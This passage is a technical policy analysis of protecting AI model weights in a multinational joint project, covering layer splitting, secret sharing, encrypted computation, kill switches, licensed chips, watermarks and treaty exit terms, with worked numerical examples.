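Later work on language models suggests that the other states might not need the missing layers. In 2024 Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to about half the layers from several open models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. After a little retraining, the models did almost as well as before on question-answering tests, though their predictions of ordinary text got gradually worse as more layers were removed. If nine states each held a ninth of the layers, the other eight could probably run the model without a state whose layers were in the deeper half, although the first and last layers are harder to do without.

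Dividing each layer among all the states would probably be worse. Martic and colleagues expect gaps within layers to be easy to repair, because networks can be trained to keep working when random parts of every layer are switched off.

The parties holding the neighbouring parts can also copy a missing part by training a replacement on the inputs and outputs they see during normal operation. Martic and colleagues mention that an attacker might have old activations, but they didn't test how much these would help.

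### When a state is absent

Splitting by layers is an n-of-n arrangement, since the model stops if any state drops out. Duplicating the pieces makes the model more resilient but weakens secrecy. Suppose the states form a ring and each of nine pieces runs in two neighbouring states. The model then keeps running if any one state drops out, but five well-chosen states together hold all the weights.

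A true six-of-nine rule is possible if the project cuts the model into 126 pieces and gives each state 56 of them, numbers calculated the same way as the locks and keys in Shamir's puzzle. Any six states would then have the whole model. But each state would hold 44% of the weights, and any five states would lack only one piece, which is less than 1% of the model and which they could probably manage without.

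It would be better to run one copy of each piece and keep an encrypted backup that only the key quorum could decrypt. If a state dropped out, at least six others would have to cooperate to decrypt the last checkpoint of its layers and continue. The interruption might last days, but no state would hold extra plaintext in the meantime.

### Pieces that go out of date

A thief could also break into one site after another and collect the pieces over several years. The pieces would still fit together because a finished model's weights don't change. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) proposes regularly changing all the pieces in a way that leaves the model's answers the same. The method, from Pluralis Research, is meant for an open network of people who pool their computers and share the income from the model. A participant in such a network could otherwise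 keep leaving and rejoining under new names until they had seen every part.

Suppose that state A holds the matrix V and state B holds the matrix U, with a semicolon separating the rows:

V = [1 2; 0 1] and U = [4; 1].

For the input (1, 1), state A computes (1, 1) × V = (1, 3) and sends the result to state B, which computes 1 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 7.

State A now draws a random matrix T that has an inverse, say T = [0 1; −1 0], and sends it to state B. State A replaces V with VT = [−2 1; −1 0], state B replaces U with T⁻¹U = [−1; 4], and both delete T. For the same input, state A now sends (−3, 1), and state B computes −3 × −1 + 1 × 4 = 7. The answer is unchanged because T and its inverse cancel out. They don't cancel if the thief combines pieces from different times:

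| State A's piece | State B's piece | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 7 |
| New | New | 7 |
| Old | New | 11 |
| New | Old | −11 |

After many such changes, a thief with an old V and a recent U would need the product of all the transforms in between. A participant knows the transforms from its own time in the network, so it can shift a piece by one step. In a language model, each layer adds to its input, which ties each piece to both of its neighbours. An attacker therefore needs every piece from within three consecutive steps. To make this harder, newcomers must wait two steps before receiving a piece.

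Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms to two small language models, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). At 32-bit precision, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.01. At lower precision, rounding errors built up and eventually ruined the models, unless the transforms were applied to a high-precision copy of the weights. With a transform every 30 seconds, inference took about 3% longer and needed 0.1% more bandwidth and 10% more accelerator memory.

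They also trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, with transforms every 100 steps. This added 1.6% to the training time and didn't affect the results. The method doesn't suit Adam, a very common training algorithm, because Adam keeps running averages of squared gradients, which lose the signs needed to apply a transform. The researchers instead used Muon, a newer algorithm that is probably acceptable for a large project, since the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a variant of it.

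To test the protection, researchers combined layers of the 1-billion-parameter model taken at different times and tried to repair the result with further training. The combined model initially performed about as badly as a random network. Getting it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model to that level from scratch.

An easier attack is possible if the same input passes through the model at both times, because an attacker who has recorded the activations can then solve for the missing transforms. Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent. A joint project should be less confident, because a member state may be able to send the model the same prompt every day.

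The transforms give no protection against participants who pool their pieces at the same moment, because the pieces must fit together for the model to work. If all nine states collude, they can assemble the complete model immediately. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that any attacker controls only a small fraction of the machines. They also ran all their experiments as simulations on a single machine.

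A state would be a far larger participant than the paper considers. Suppose a model has nine stages with three copies of each, and the project randomly reassigns all the machines every 30 seconds. By the paper's formula, a state that supplied a ninth of the machines would have about a 72% chance of obtaining every stage within half an hour, close enough in time for the stages to fit together. The states should therefore agree on a permanent assignment of layers.

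The transforms then work much like refreshing key shares, because they make pieces stolen earlier useless. However, Long and colleagues warn that some safety evaluations become impossible if nobody can inspect the full weights. The states could still test how the model behaves, but researchers couldn't examine its internal workings as a whole.

### Multiplying numbers that nobody knows

Secure multiparty computation hides the weights even from the machines that use them. Each weight is split into random-looking parts, and the parties calculate with the parts. Suppose that two states want to multiply a weight of 7 by an input of 5, modulo 97, without either state learning the weight or the input. They also need a set of random numbers a, b and c, where c = ab, prepared in advance and divided in the same way:

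| | Value | State 1's part | State 2's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 7 | 60 | 44 |
| Input | 5 | 90 | 12 |
| a | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| b | 30 | 70 | 57 |
| c | 18 | 40 | 75 |

1. Each state subtracts its part of a from its part of the weight and publishes the result. The two results, 49 and 35, add up to 84.
2. The states do the same with the input and b. The results, 20 and 52, add up to 72.
3. State 1 computes 40 + 84 × 70 + 72 × 11 + 84 × 72 = 53. State 2 computes 75 + 84 × 57 + 72 × 9 = 79.

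The parts 53 and 79 add up to 132, which is 35 modulo 97, as it should be. The published numbers reveal nothing, because a and b are random and the states never reuse them. In a real model, the states would use 53 and 79 as parts of the input to the next layer instead of adding them up.

In this version, both states have to take part. If the project instead divides all five numbers into Shamir shares, any six of nine states can carry out the same steps, while five together learn nothing. Multiparty computation can therefore follow the same m-of-n rule as the key quorum. Splitting the model by layers could follow that rule only by giving five states almost the whole model.

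The weak point is the dealer who prepares a, b and c. A dealer who remembers that a was 20 can add it to the published 84 and get 104, which is 7 modulo 97. The states can generate a, b and c jointly instead, but this takes much more work.

### Multiplying encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, one machine does the whole calculation on ciphertext. ElGamal, the scheme from the threshold decryption example, can already multiply encrypted numbers. To encrypt a number directly, the sender multiplies it by yʳ and puts gʳ in front of the result. With g = 16, the public key y = 25 and arithmetic modulo 389, a weight of 7 encrypted with r = 8 becomes (13, 262), and an input of 5 encrypted with r = 2 becomes (256, 13).

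A machine without access to either number multiplies the ciphertexts element by element and gets (216, 294). To decrypt the result, states 1, 3 and 5 work modulo 389, using their shares to compute 216⁴² = 164 and then dividing 294 by 164 to get 35, without anyone decrypting the 7 or the 5.

A model also has to add, which ElGamal can't do with numbers encrypted like this. Fully homomorphic encryption supports both addition and multiplication. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) describes CKKS, a scheme that works with approximate real numbers. Every ciphertext contains a little random noise, and each multiplication uses up part of a fixed allowance. When the allowance runs out, the machine has to refresh the ciphertext through a computationally intensive procedure called bootstrapping.

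The states could encrypt the weights with a joint public key and let the host run the model on ciphertext. The host could read neither the weights nor the answers, and decrypting each answer would require partial decryptions from the states. In the software that Narasimhan uses, all the parties must contribute to each decryption, so one absent state would stop the service. Cryptographers have also designed m-of-n versions.

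A dishonest host could submit an encrypted weight in place of an answer and have the states decrypt it. To prevent this, the states would need proof that each ciphertext came from running the model, which would require considerably more computation. Narasimhan's software has no such check because it is designed for parties that follow the protocol.

### How slow it is

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems that run language models and similar networks with these methods. The table gives the time per token for four leading systems. The figures for 70 billion parameters are projections.

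| System | Method | Models of 7 to 13 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (2024) | Multiparty computation, two servers and a dealer | 23 to 38 seconds | 2 minutes |
| PUMA (2023) | Multiparty computation, three servers | 164 seconds | 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee (2025) | Both methods combined | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| NEXUS (2025) | Homomorphic encryption, 32 requests at once | 52 seconds | 8 minutes |
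| NEXUS, single request | Homomorphic encryption | 28 minutes | 4 hours |
| Ordinary inference | None | Under 0.1 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |

The systems make different assumptions, so the rows are not a ranking. SIGMA's times, for example, exclude preparation, in which the dealer would have to supply about 1.4 terabytes of single-use keys for each token from a 70-billion-parameter model. Sending those keys would take some 20 minutes over a fast local network. Das and colleagues could directly compare only one of 1,891 pairs of systems.

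SIGMA would take about 16 hours to produce a 500-token answer from a 70-billion-parameter model, not counting the time to send keys. PUMA would take more than nine days. An ordinary server that takes 30 milliseconds per token needs 15 seconds.

Progress in 2026 has been modest by comparison. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports running BERT-large, a model with about 0.3 billion parameters, in 3.0 seconds, compared with 4.0 for SIGMA. *Cachemir* (2026) and *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describe homomorphic encryption for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single accelerator, while *TurboFHE* (2026) uses several. According to Das and colleagues, who collected papers until July 2026, the largest conventional model with full cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024.

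These figures probably understate the overhead for a joint project. Most of this research aims to protect customers who send private data to a company. Fan and colleagues, for instance, hide the user's prompt from the server. Researchers who speak of protecting the model usually mean hiding it from the customer, while the server's owner can still read it. The states need to hide the weights from whoever runs the servers, and multiplication has more overhead when the weights are secret too. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every party follows the protocol, though it may try to learn secrets from what it sees. A state that fears defection can't assume this, and protecting against active cheating adds considerably more overhead.

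Distance adds to the delay because the parties in a multiparty computation must exchange messages throughout the calculation, especially for steps other than simple multiplication or addition. If one token took 2,000 exchanges, one after another, and each round trip between London and Tokyo took 0.2 seconds, the parties would spend nearly seven minutes per token waiting for messages.

In 2024 Reuel and colleagues estimated that these methods slow a model down about 100-fold, based on papers from 2019 to 2023. Das and colleagues now estimate a slowdown of between 1,000-fold and 100,000-fold for a 70-billion-parameter model. The newer estimate is higher because researchers are applying the methods to much larger and more complicated models, not because the methods have become slower.

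That review covers only inference. In 2018, Martic and colleagues ruled out both methods for training large networks, and models have grown enormously since. If training slowed even a thousandfold and costs rose in proportion, a $0.5 billion run would cost $500 billion.

### What a joint project could use

| | Splitting by layers | Splitting with transforms | Multiparty computation | Homomorphic encryption |
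|---|---|---|---|---|
| What too small a group learns | Its own layers, and perhaps enough to rebuild the rest | The same, but pieces stolen at different times don't fit | Nothing, if the parties follow the protocol | Nothing, if the parties follow the protocol |
| Speed | Close to normal, apart from network delays | About 3% slower than plain splitting | At least 1,000 times slower | At least 1,000 times slower |
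| If one state is absent | The model stops, unless someone has a copy of its layers | The same | Any m states can continue, with Shamir shares | Depends on the scheme, and some software needs every state |
| Training a large model | Feasible | Tested only on small models | Impractical | Impractical |

Only splitting is fast enough for a frontier model today. Long and colleagues mention that Petals, which runs split models over the internet, has reached 6 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. That is slow for a commercial service but usable for many government purposes.

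Training a split model across borders takes much more bandwidth. If a run processes 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, and the activations for one token take up 32 kilobytes at each boundary between states, a state in the middle of the chain sends about 1.2 terabits per second. Half of this is activations going to the next state, and half is gradients going to the previous one. Dedicated fibre can carry that much, and compression would reduce it. But a link of this capacity could also carry the state's own 222 gigabytes of weights in under two seconds, so the states couldn't rely on slow connections to prevent the weights from being copied out.

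Combining splitting with confidential computing would therefore make sense, so that the operator of each site can't easily read even its own layers. A government that defeated the hardware protections in its own territory would then get only part of the model. Two or three sites in different blocs would provide much of this benefit with fewer delays than nine. With one site in a Five Eyes country and one in a chip-supply state, each would hold half the layers, and neither bloc could run the complete model alone. States without a site would still need inspectors at both, because the two hosts together could assemble the whole model without asking anyone else.

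## What happens when a state leaves or seizes the computers?

All the arrangements so far assume that the nine states remain partners. If one withdraws lawfully and nobody changes the keys, opening a checkpoint takes six of the remaining eight states, and the state that left still has a working share. In the table, each remaining share again has an independent 5% chance of loss and a 5% chance of theft.

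| States that have left | Quorum among the rest | Chance of lockout if the leavers withhold their shares | Thefts per million if the leavers' shares reach a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 9 | 0.06% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.6% | 15 |
| 2 | 6 of 7 | 4.4% | 190 |
| 3 | 6 of 6 | 26% | 2,200 |
| 4 | None | 100% | 23,000 |

Decryption takes six of the nine states' shares, so once four states have left, the other five can't read the files without them. A thief who had the four leavers' shares would need only two more. The members should therefore issue new shares whenever a state leaves.

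### Refreshing the shares

In 1991 Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung considered an attacker who breaks into different computers at different times and may eventually have visited them all. Their answer was to keep changing what the computers store. Amir Herzberg and colleagues applied this to Shamir's scheme in 1995, under the name proactive secret sharing:

1. Each state draws a random polynomial of the usual degree with no constant term, and sends every other state the value at that state's number.
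2. Each state adds all the values for its own number to its old share.
3. Each state destroys its old share and the values it received.

A polynomial without a constant term is zero at x = 0, so every share changes but the secret doesn't. In the 3-of-5 example, suppose that the states' random polynomials add up to 11x + 4x²:

| State | Old share | 11x + 4x² (modulo 97) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
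| 1 | 64 | 15 | 79 |
| 2 | 3 | 38 | 41 |
| 3 | 53 | 69 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 11 | 31 |
| 5 | 1 | 58 | 59 |

States 1, 3 and 5 use the same multipliers as before and get 14 × 79 + 23 × 25 + 61 × 59 = 5,280, which is still 42 modulo 97. Old shares can't be combined with new ones. If state 1 submits its old share, 64, with the other two states' new shares, the result is 26 instead of 42.

A state about to leave could sabotage the procedure by using a nonzero constant term, which would change the secret and lock everyone out. Feldman's commitments prevent this because anyone can check that the commitment to the constant term is g⁰ = 1, which means the term is zero.

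Regular refreshing makes slow theft much harder. If each share has a 5% risk of being stolen, spread evenly over ten years, and the states refresh every year, a thief has to collect six shares within the same year. The chance of this happening within the decade is less than one in ten billion, compared with about one in a million without refreshing. Refreshing does little against a breach that exposes many shares at once.

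However, the old shares still work with one another. Anyone who collects 64, 53 and 1 can compute 42, as before the refresh. At least three of the five states must therefore destroy their old shares, including backups. In a six-of-nine quorum, at least four of the nine must do so. The state that left may well keep its share, and it would then need only five more old shares to make a quorum. If each of the other eight states has an independent 20% chance of overlooking an old copy, there is a 1% chance that at least five do. If the chance is 50% for each, it is 36%.

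### Moving the key to a new group

Refreshing the shares alone keeps the threshold at six. Yair Frankel and colleagues showed in 1997 how to change the holders and the threshold as well. In resharing, each old holder treats its share as a secret and divides it among the new holders, using the new threshold.

Suppose that states 4 and 5 leave the example after the refresh, and the other three want any two of them to be able to recover the secret. Each draws a random line that starts at its current share:

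| From | Line | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 79 + 10x | 89 | 2 | 12 |
| State 2 | 41 + 20x | 61 | 81 | 4 |
| State 3 | 25 + 40x | 65 | 8 | 48 |
| New share | | 52 | 62 | 72 |

Each state multiplies the numbers in its column by 3, −3 and 1, the multipliers for states 1, 2 and 3, and adds the results. State 1, for example, computes 3 × 89 − 3 × 61 + 65 = 149, which is 52 modulo 97. The new shares lie on the line 42 + 10x, so states 1 and 2 can recover the secret as 2 × 52 − 62 = 42. Nobody has to compute 42 during the procedure, and the public key stays the same.

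Six of the nine old holders must take part in a resharing, so if four states leave on the same day and refuse to help, the remaining five cannot reshare. If the four leave a few weeks apart, and the members reshare promptly after each departure with a two-thirds threshold, rounded up, the quorum would go from six of nine to six of eight, five of seven, four of six and finally four of five, and the project could continue.

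The same procedure can expel a member. Any six states can reshare the key only among themselves, or give a share to a tenth state that the other three oppose. The treaty can require eight signatures for a change of membership, but the cryptography can't enforce that.

In June 2025 Victor Shoup presented a way to encrypt Shamir shares so that others can verify them, which makes resharing easy to implement. According to the IACR, the method suits groups of up to about 13 holders that reshare only occasionally. If the project instead uses a separately encrypted packet for each state, it must replace the packets, and at least four states must destroy the private keys that open the old ones.

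### Re-encrypting the checkpoints

Resharing leaves the private key unchanged, so six old shares can open every checkpoint the project has protected with it. The members can protect future checkpoints with very little effort by generating a new key pair and switching the training computers to the new public key.

For existing checkpoints, the right measure depends on what the leaver has kept:

| The leaver has | What protects the checkpoint |
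|---|---|
| No copy of the encrypted file | Re-encrypting the file, in case the leaver steals it later |
| The encrypted file, but not its wrapped data key | Wrapping the data key with a new key and deleting the old wrapped version |
| The encrypted file and its wrapped data key | Destroying at least four of the nine old shares |
| The encrypted file and the data key itself | Nothing |

Re-encryption has no effect on a copy in the leaver's own archive. It can also expose the weights, because a machine that replaces the old encryption holds them in plaintext while it works. The members can avoid this by adding a second layer of encryption, under a new key, on top of the first and deleting the version with one layer. Reading a hundred checkpoints of two terabytes each at 10 gigabits per second would take about 44 hours.

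A state that hosted the storage probably had the chance to copy everything in it, so after it leaves, destroying the old shares matters far more than re-encrypting the files.

### The League of Entropy

The League of Entropy, a group of organisations that produces public random numbers, has been passing a shared key from one set of holders to the next for years. The numbers are useful for lotteries and blockchains because no single organisation can predict or influence them. Members run the drand software on servers called nodes. Every 30 seconds, the nodes make a threshold signature, and its hash is the random number.

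The League of Entropy (2020) launched its production network on 10 August 2020. Its founding members included Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL, Kudelski Security, Protocol Labs and the University of Chile. According to drand's *QRL joins The League of Entropy* (2021), the members evaluate, vote on and admit newcomers every quarter, and candidates must first prove themselves on a test network. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler's *tlock* counted 21 nodes at 18 organisations in March 2023. An undated drand page, *Join us as a partner!*, gives 15 organisations and lists former members as "alumni".

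The threshold must be more than half of the nodes. drand's *Concepts* describes resharing much as above, with each old node building a new polynomial around its share. The old and new groups may overlap or be entirely separate. Nodes that receive a bad share complain, and the sender must then publish the correct one. In the specification's example, each phase lasts at most 30 seconds and the whole exchange at most 90 seconds. The public key stays the same, so users of the random numbers don't have to change anything.

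drand's record is good. Gailly and colleagues reported no disruptions between its launch and March 2023, and Protocol Labs' nodes had 100% uptime in the 90 days to 28 February 2026, according to drand's status page. The League of Entropy's funding plan includes a resharing ceremony in each of four quarters, up to the end of 2026. The network also survived when Protocol Labs, one of its founders, turned its drand team into a separate company, Randamu, which was to keep running Protocol Labs' nodes. A ministry that loses its cybersecurity agency in a reshuffle would need a similar handover.

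States would have to be stricter than drand in some respects. drand's *Security Model* assumes that the coordinator who collects the members' public keys is fully honest. It also acknowledges that a dishonest node could send different data to different members, leaving two halves of the group with different public keys. The nodes detect this afterwards by comparing results. Nine governments can exchange public keys in person, and should compare results before anyone destroys an old share.

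As far as its published record shows, the League hasn't faced a hostile member with much to gain from an old share. Most of what its key produces becomes public within seconds anyway. Timelock encryption, which Gailly and colleagues built on top of the network, is a closer parallel to model weights. Anyone can encrypt a message to a future date, and the League's signature for that date decrypts it. If enough former members pooled shares from the same period, they could open all such messages early, however often the League had reshared since.

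### When the host keeps the computers

A state that hosts the computers can leave without giving notice. Suppose the model is serving users under a valid release order when the host sends troops into the data centre, expels the inspectors and disconnects the outside lines. The machines already have the weights, so the host doesn't need a quorum to keep using the approved software until the order expires. If it can extract the plaintext weights from memory, it can use the model however it likes.

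The keys still protect the other encrypted checkpoints at the site, and the other eight states can reshare the keys without the host and open the latest checkpoint elsewhere. Forethought's draft treaty places half of the computing power outside the United States, so these states would have somewhere to run it. This would let them compete with the host but would not give them control over it.

### Kill switches for every founder

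MacAskill proposes kill switches to guard against a seizure but doesn't describe how they would work. They should be dead man's switches, which stop the machines if a regular signal from the members fails to arrive. A button in Tokyo that shuts down machines in Virginia would be useless once someone cut the cable, and a government that planned a seizure would do that first.

Cutting the power would clear the accelerators' memory. Unless the host had already copied the weights or the data key, it would need a quorum to load the model again. But a host that can read the memory would have a copy of the weights before the other leaders heard of the seizure. Links between AI servers commonly carry 400 gigabits per second, which is fast enough to copy two terabytes in 40 seconds. Against such a host, the switch would only prevent use of those machines until the host repaired them.

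False alarms are likely if any leader can trigger the switch alone. If each of nine states has an independent 1% chance per year of triggering it by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 60%. A false alarm is tolerable if it results in a power cut and a new release order, but much less so if it destroys the hardware, since 10,000 accelerators at $40,000 each cost $400 million.

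Blackmail is harder to prevent, because a leader who threatens to stop everyone's model loses little by carrying out the threat, especially if the leader's own country hardly uses the model. The switches could also make a crisis worse if a host that feared blackmail disconnected them as a precaution, because its partners would take this for the start of a seizure and trigger whatever switches still worked. The two-state rule suggested earlier for pauses would reduce both risks, but a dead man's switch would then have to let the machines keep running when only one state's signal stopped.

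In a footnote to Forethought's newsletter edition, MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept kill switches: "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this".

### Chips with nine owners

The same footnote gives a milder proposal from Lukas Finnveden. Each founding member would own a fixed fraction of the accelerators and could destroy its share at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement.

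A state can destroy only its own property, which limits the damage from a mistake or a threat. A departing state can also sell its chips or take them home, which makes an orderly exit simpler.

The threat of destroying chips doesn't restrain a host if every state keeps its chips on its own soil, because the host loses nothing when the others destroy theirs. For the threat to work, the owners would have to mix their chips in every data centre, and each would need a way to destroy its own chips that the host couldn't disable. With equal ownership, the other eight states could then destroy 89% of the chips at any site. If ownership followed the founders' equity, they could destroy only 22%.

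Even destroying 89% of the chips would not take the model away from the host. If a site had 10,000 accelerators, about 1,100 would be left, and the two-terabyte model fits on eleven, so the host could run a hundred copies. Destroying the chips would slow down the host's next training run and reduce the number of users it could serve, but it wouldn't stop the host from copying the model. The proposal would be much stronger if the model were also split by layers. If each state's chips held only that state's layers, destroying them would remove part of the model, unless the host had already copied those layers.

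### Chips that stop without a licence

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the dead man's switch into the accelerator itself. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control some essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data. Each block works as follows:

1. It starts with an allowance of zero when the chip is switched on.
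2. It generates a random number and sends it out to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key built into the circuit, and increases its allowance.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work.

A new random number each time prevents the operator from reusing an old licence. To unlock a chip, an attacker has to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. Nobody has built such a chip, and he expects that designing one and replacing existing accelerators will take years.

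In a joint project, a quorum would hold the licence key, which Petrie suggests as a protection against theft. If the host seized the data centre, the other members would stop signing and the chips would stop after a while. Petrie mentions licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't halt everything. The host would have those days to use the model. It might have longer, because the allowance counts operations rather than time, and a chip that runs at a tenth of its speed makes a week's licence last ten weeks. (An advantage of counting operations is that the host can't cheat by setting back a clock.)

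The licence doesn't prevent copying. The host can move the plaintext weights to any accelerator that lacks security blocks, including all those sold before the design existed. Petrie aims to stop unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, mainly by a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion. He calls a state that openly unlocks chips in its possession the "ambitious" case. Such a state would need only eleven working accelerators to run the example model, so it could ruin many others while learning to bypass the blocks. Licences would be far better at keeping it from using the whole data centre.

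Licences that must be renewed also give any four of nine states the power to switch off every chip in the project. As with short release orders, every renewal gives those states a chance to bargain. Failing to sign has the same effect as refusing, so a cyberattack on four ministries could cause a shutdown. Renewal would also have to be automatic, because a site with 10,000 chips and 1,000 blocks per chip needs ten million signatures each time, far too many for officials to approve one by one. Each state's device would keep signing until someone told it to stop.

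When a state leaves, the remaining members can't replace the public key built into the chips without replacing the chips themselves. They have to reshare the old private key, and six old shares can still unlock the chips for as long as the chips last. Losing too many shares would be just as serious, because no one could issue another licence. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit both kinds of damage.

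### Recognising a leaked copy

If a copy leaks anyway, the members may want to prove it is theirs. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights that someone with a secret key can detect. In *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking*, Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas (2026) divide that key with Shamir's scheme, so that only a quorum can test a suspect model and no smaller group learns enough from its shares to remove the pattern.

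The key is a list of random numbers, one for each weight. During training, each participant adds its part of the key, greatly scaled down, to the changes it submits. A protocol adds up the submissions without revealing any of them, and the sum pushes the weights slightly in the direction of the key. To test a suspect model, each member of a quorum multiplies the model's weights by its own share of the key and adds up the products. The quorum then uses Shamir's multipliers to combine these totals into a measure of how closely the weights follow the key, without reassembling the key. The researchers count a model as marked if the result is at least four standard deviations above what they found for unmarked models, which should happen by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

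In tests on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with 4 to 128 participants, the watermark lowered accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points or less at the recommended strength. It remained detectable after an attacker removed 90% of the weights, stored each weight in four bits, or retrained the model on up to 20% of the original data. When participants used separate watermarks instead, the watermarks became too weak to detect with 16 or more participants.

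Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the old one, reliably removed the watermark. It takes a lot of computing power and data, both of which a government has. The researchers also assume that everyone follows the protocol during training, and they did not test any language models. For a trillion-parameter model, each state's share of the key would contain a trillion numbers, so the states would be guarding terabytes again instead of 32 bytes.

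The test requires the suspect's weights, so it would work well on a published model but not on one that a government runs in a closed building. It also can't identify who leaked the model, because every copy contains the same pattern. To identify the leaker, the project would have to give each site a slightly different version, and two sites that compared their versions might find the differences.

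The members should choose the watermark's threshold separately from the one for decryption. If testing for the watermark requires six of the nine members, four states that want to protect an ally could prevent the test. If it requires only four, blocking the test would take six states, but any four could reconstruct the key and try to erase the watermark.

### Exit terms for a treaty

Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. It makes the project the owner of the models, so a departing state would have no claim to the weights. But it does not specify what would happen to the state's key share, its copies of the weights or its staff.

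For the **keys**, timing matters most. Treaties often require notice before a withdrawal, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. A departing state could use the notice period to collect copies. The other members should therefore reshare at once and remove that state from the list of approved signers, though its duty to pay could continue until the period ends. The treaty should set the new threshold for every possible number of members, so that they don't have to negotiate it in a crisis. It should also require witnesses when the remaining states destroy their old shares.

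A state that leaves should return or delete its copies of encrypted checkpoints, though no one can verify that it has. If it hosts computers, the other members should end the release orders for its territory and watch the machines being switched off while their inspectors still have access. The departing state shouldn't receive a plaintext copy as compensation for its investment, because every member could then obtain the model by leaving. A payment would be safer. A founder with 1.9% of the equity, for example, would have contributed about $125 million to a $6.6 billion training run.

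**Staff knowledge** is the hardest to control. Engineers who go home remember the model's design, how they prepared the data and which experiments failed. The project can change the passwords, seals and camera positions they know about, and make them wait before joining a competitor. It could also give them the right to stay when their government leaves, because MacAskill warns that other states could threaten to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. Dividing the work so that no country's staff knows the whole method would give more protection but slow down training.

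The draft gives members some leverage over a state that has left, because non-members "in good standing" can buy access to the models and receive part of the profits. In return, they must not attack members or train models with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. But members need two thirds of the votes to decide who is in good standing, and to enforce the agreement generally. With 52%, the United States could block any decision against itself. The other members would need a rule that excludes the accused state from the vote, or penalties that take effect without a vote, such as an automatic stop to deliveries of chip-making equipment.
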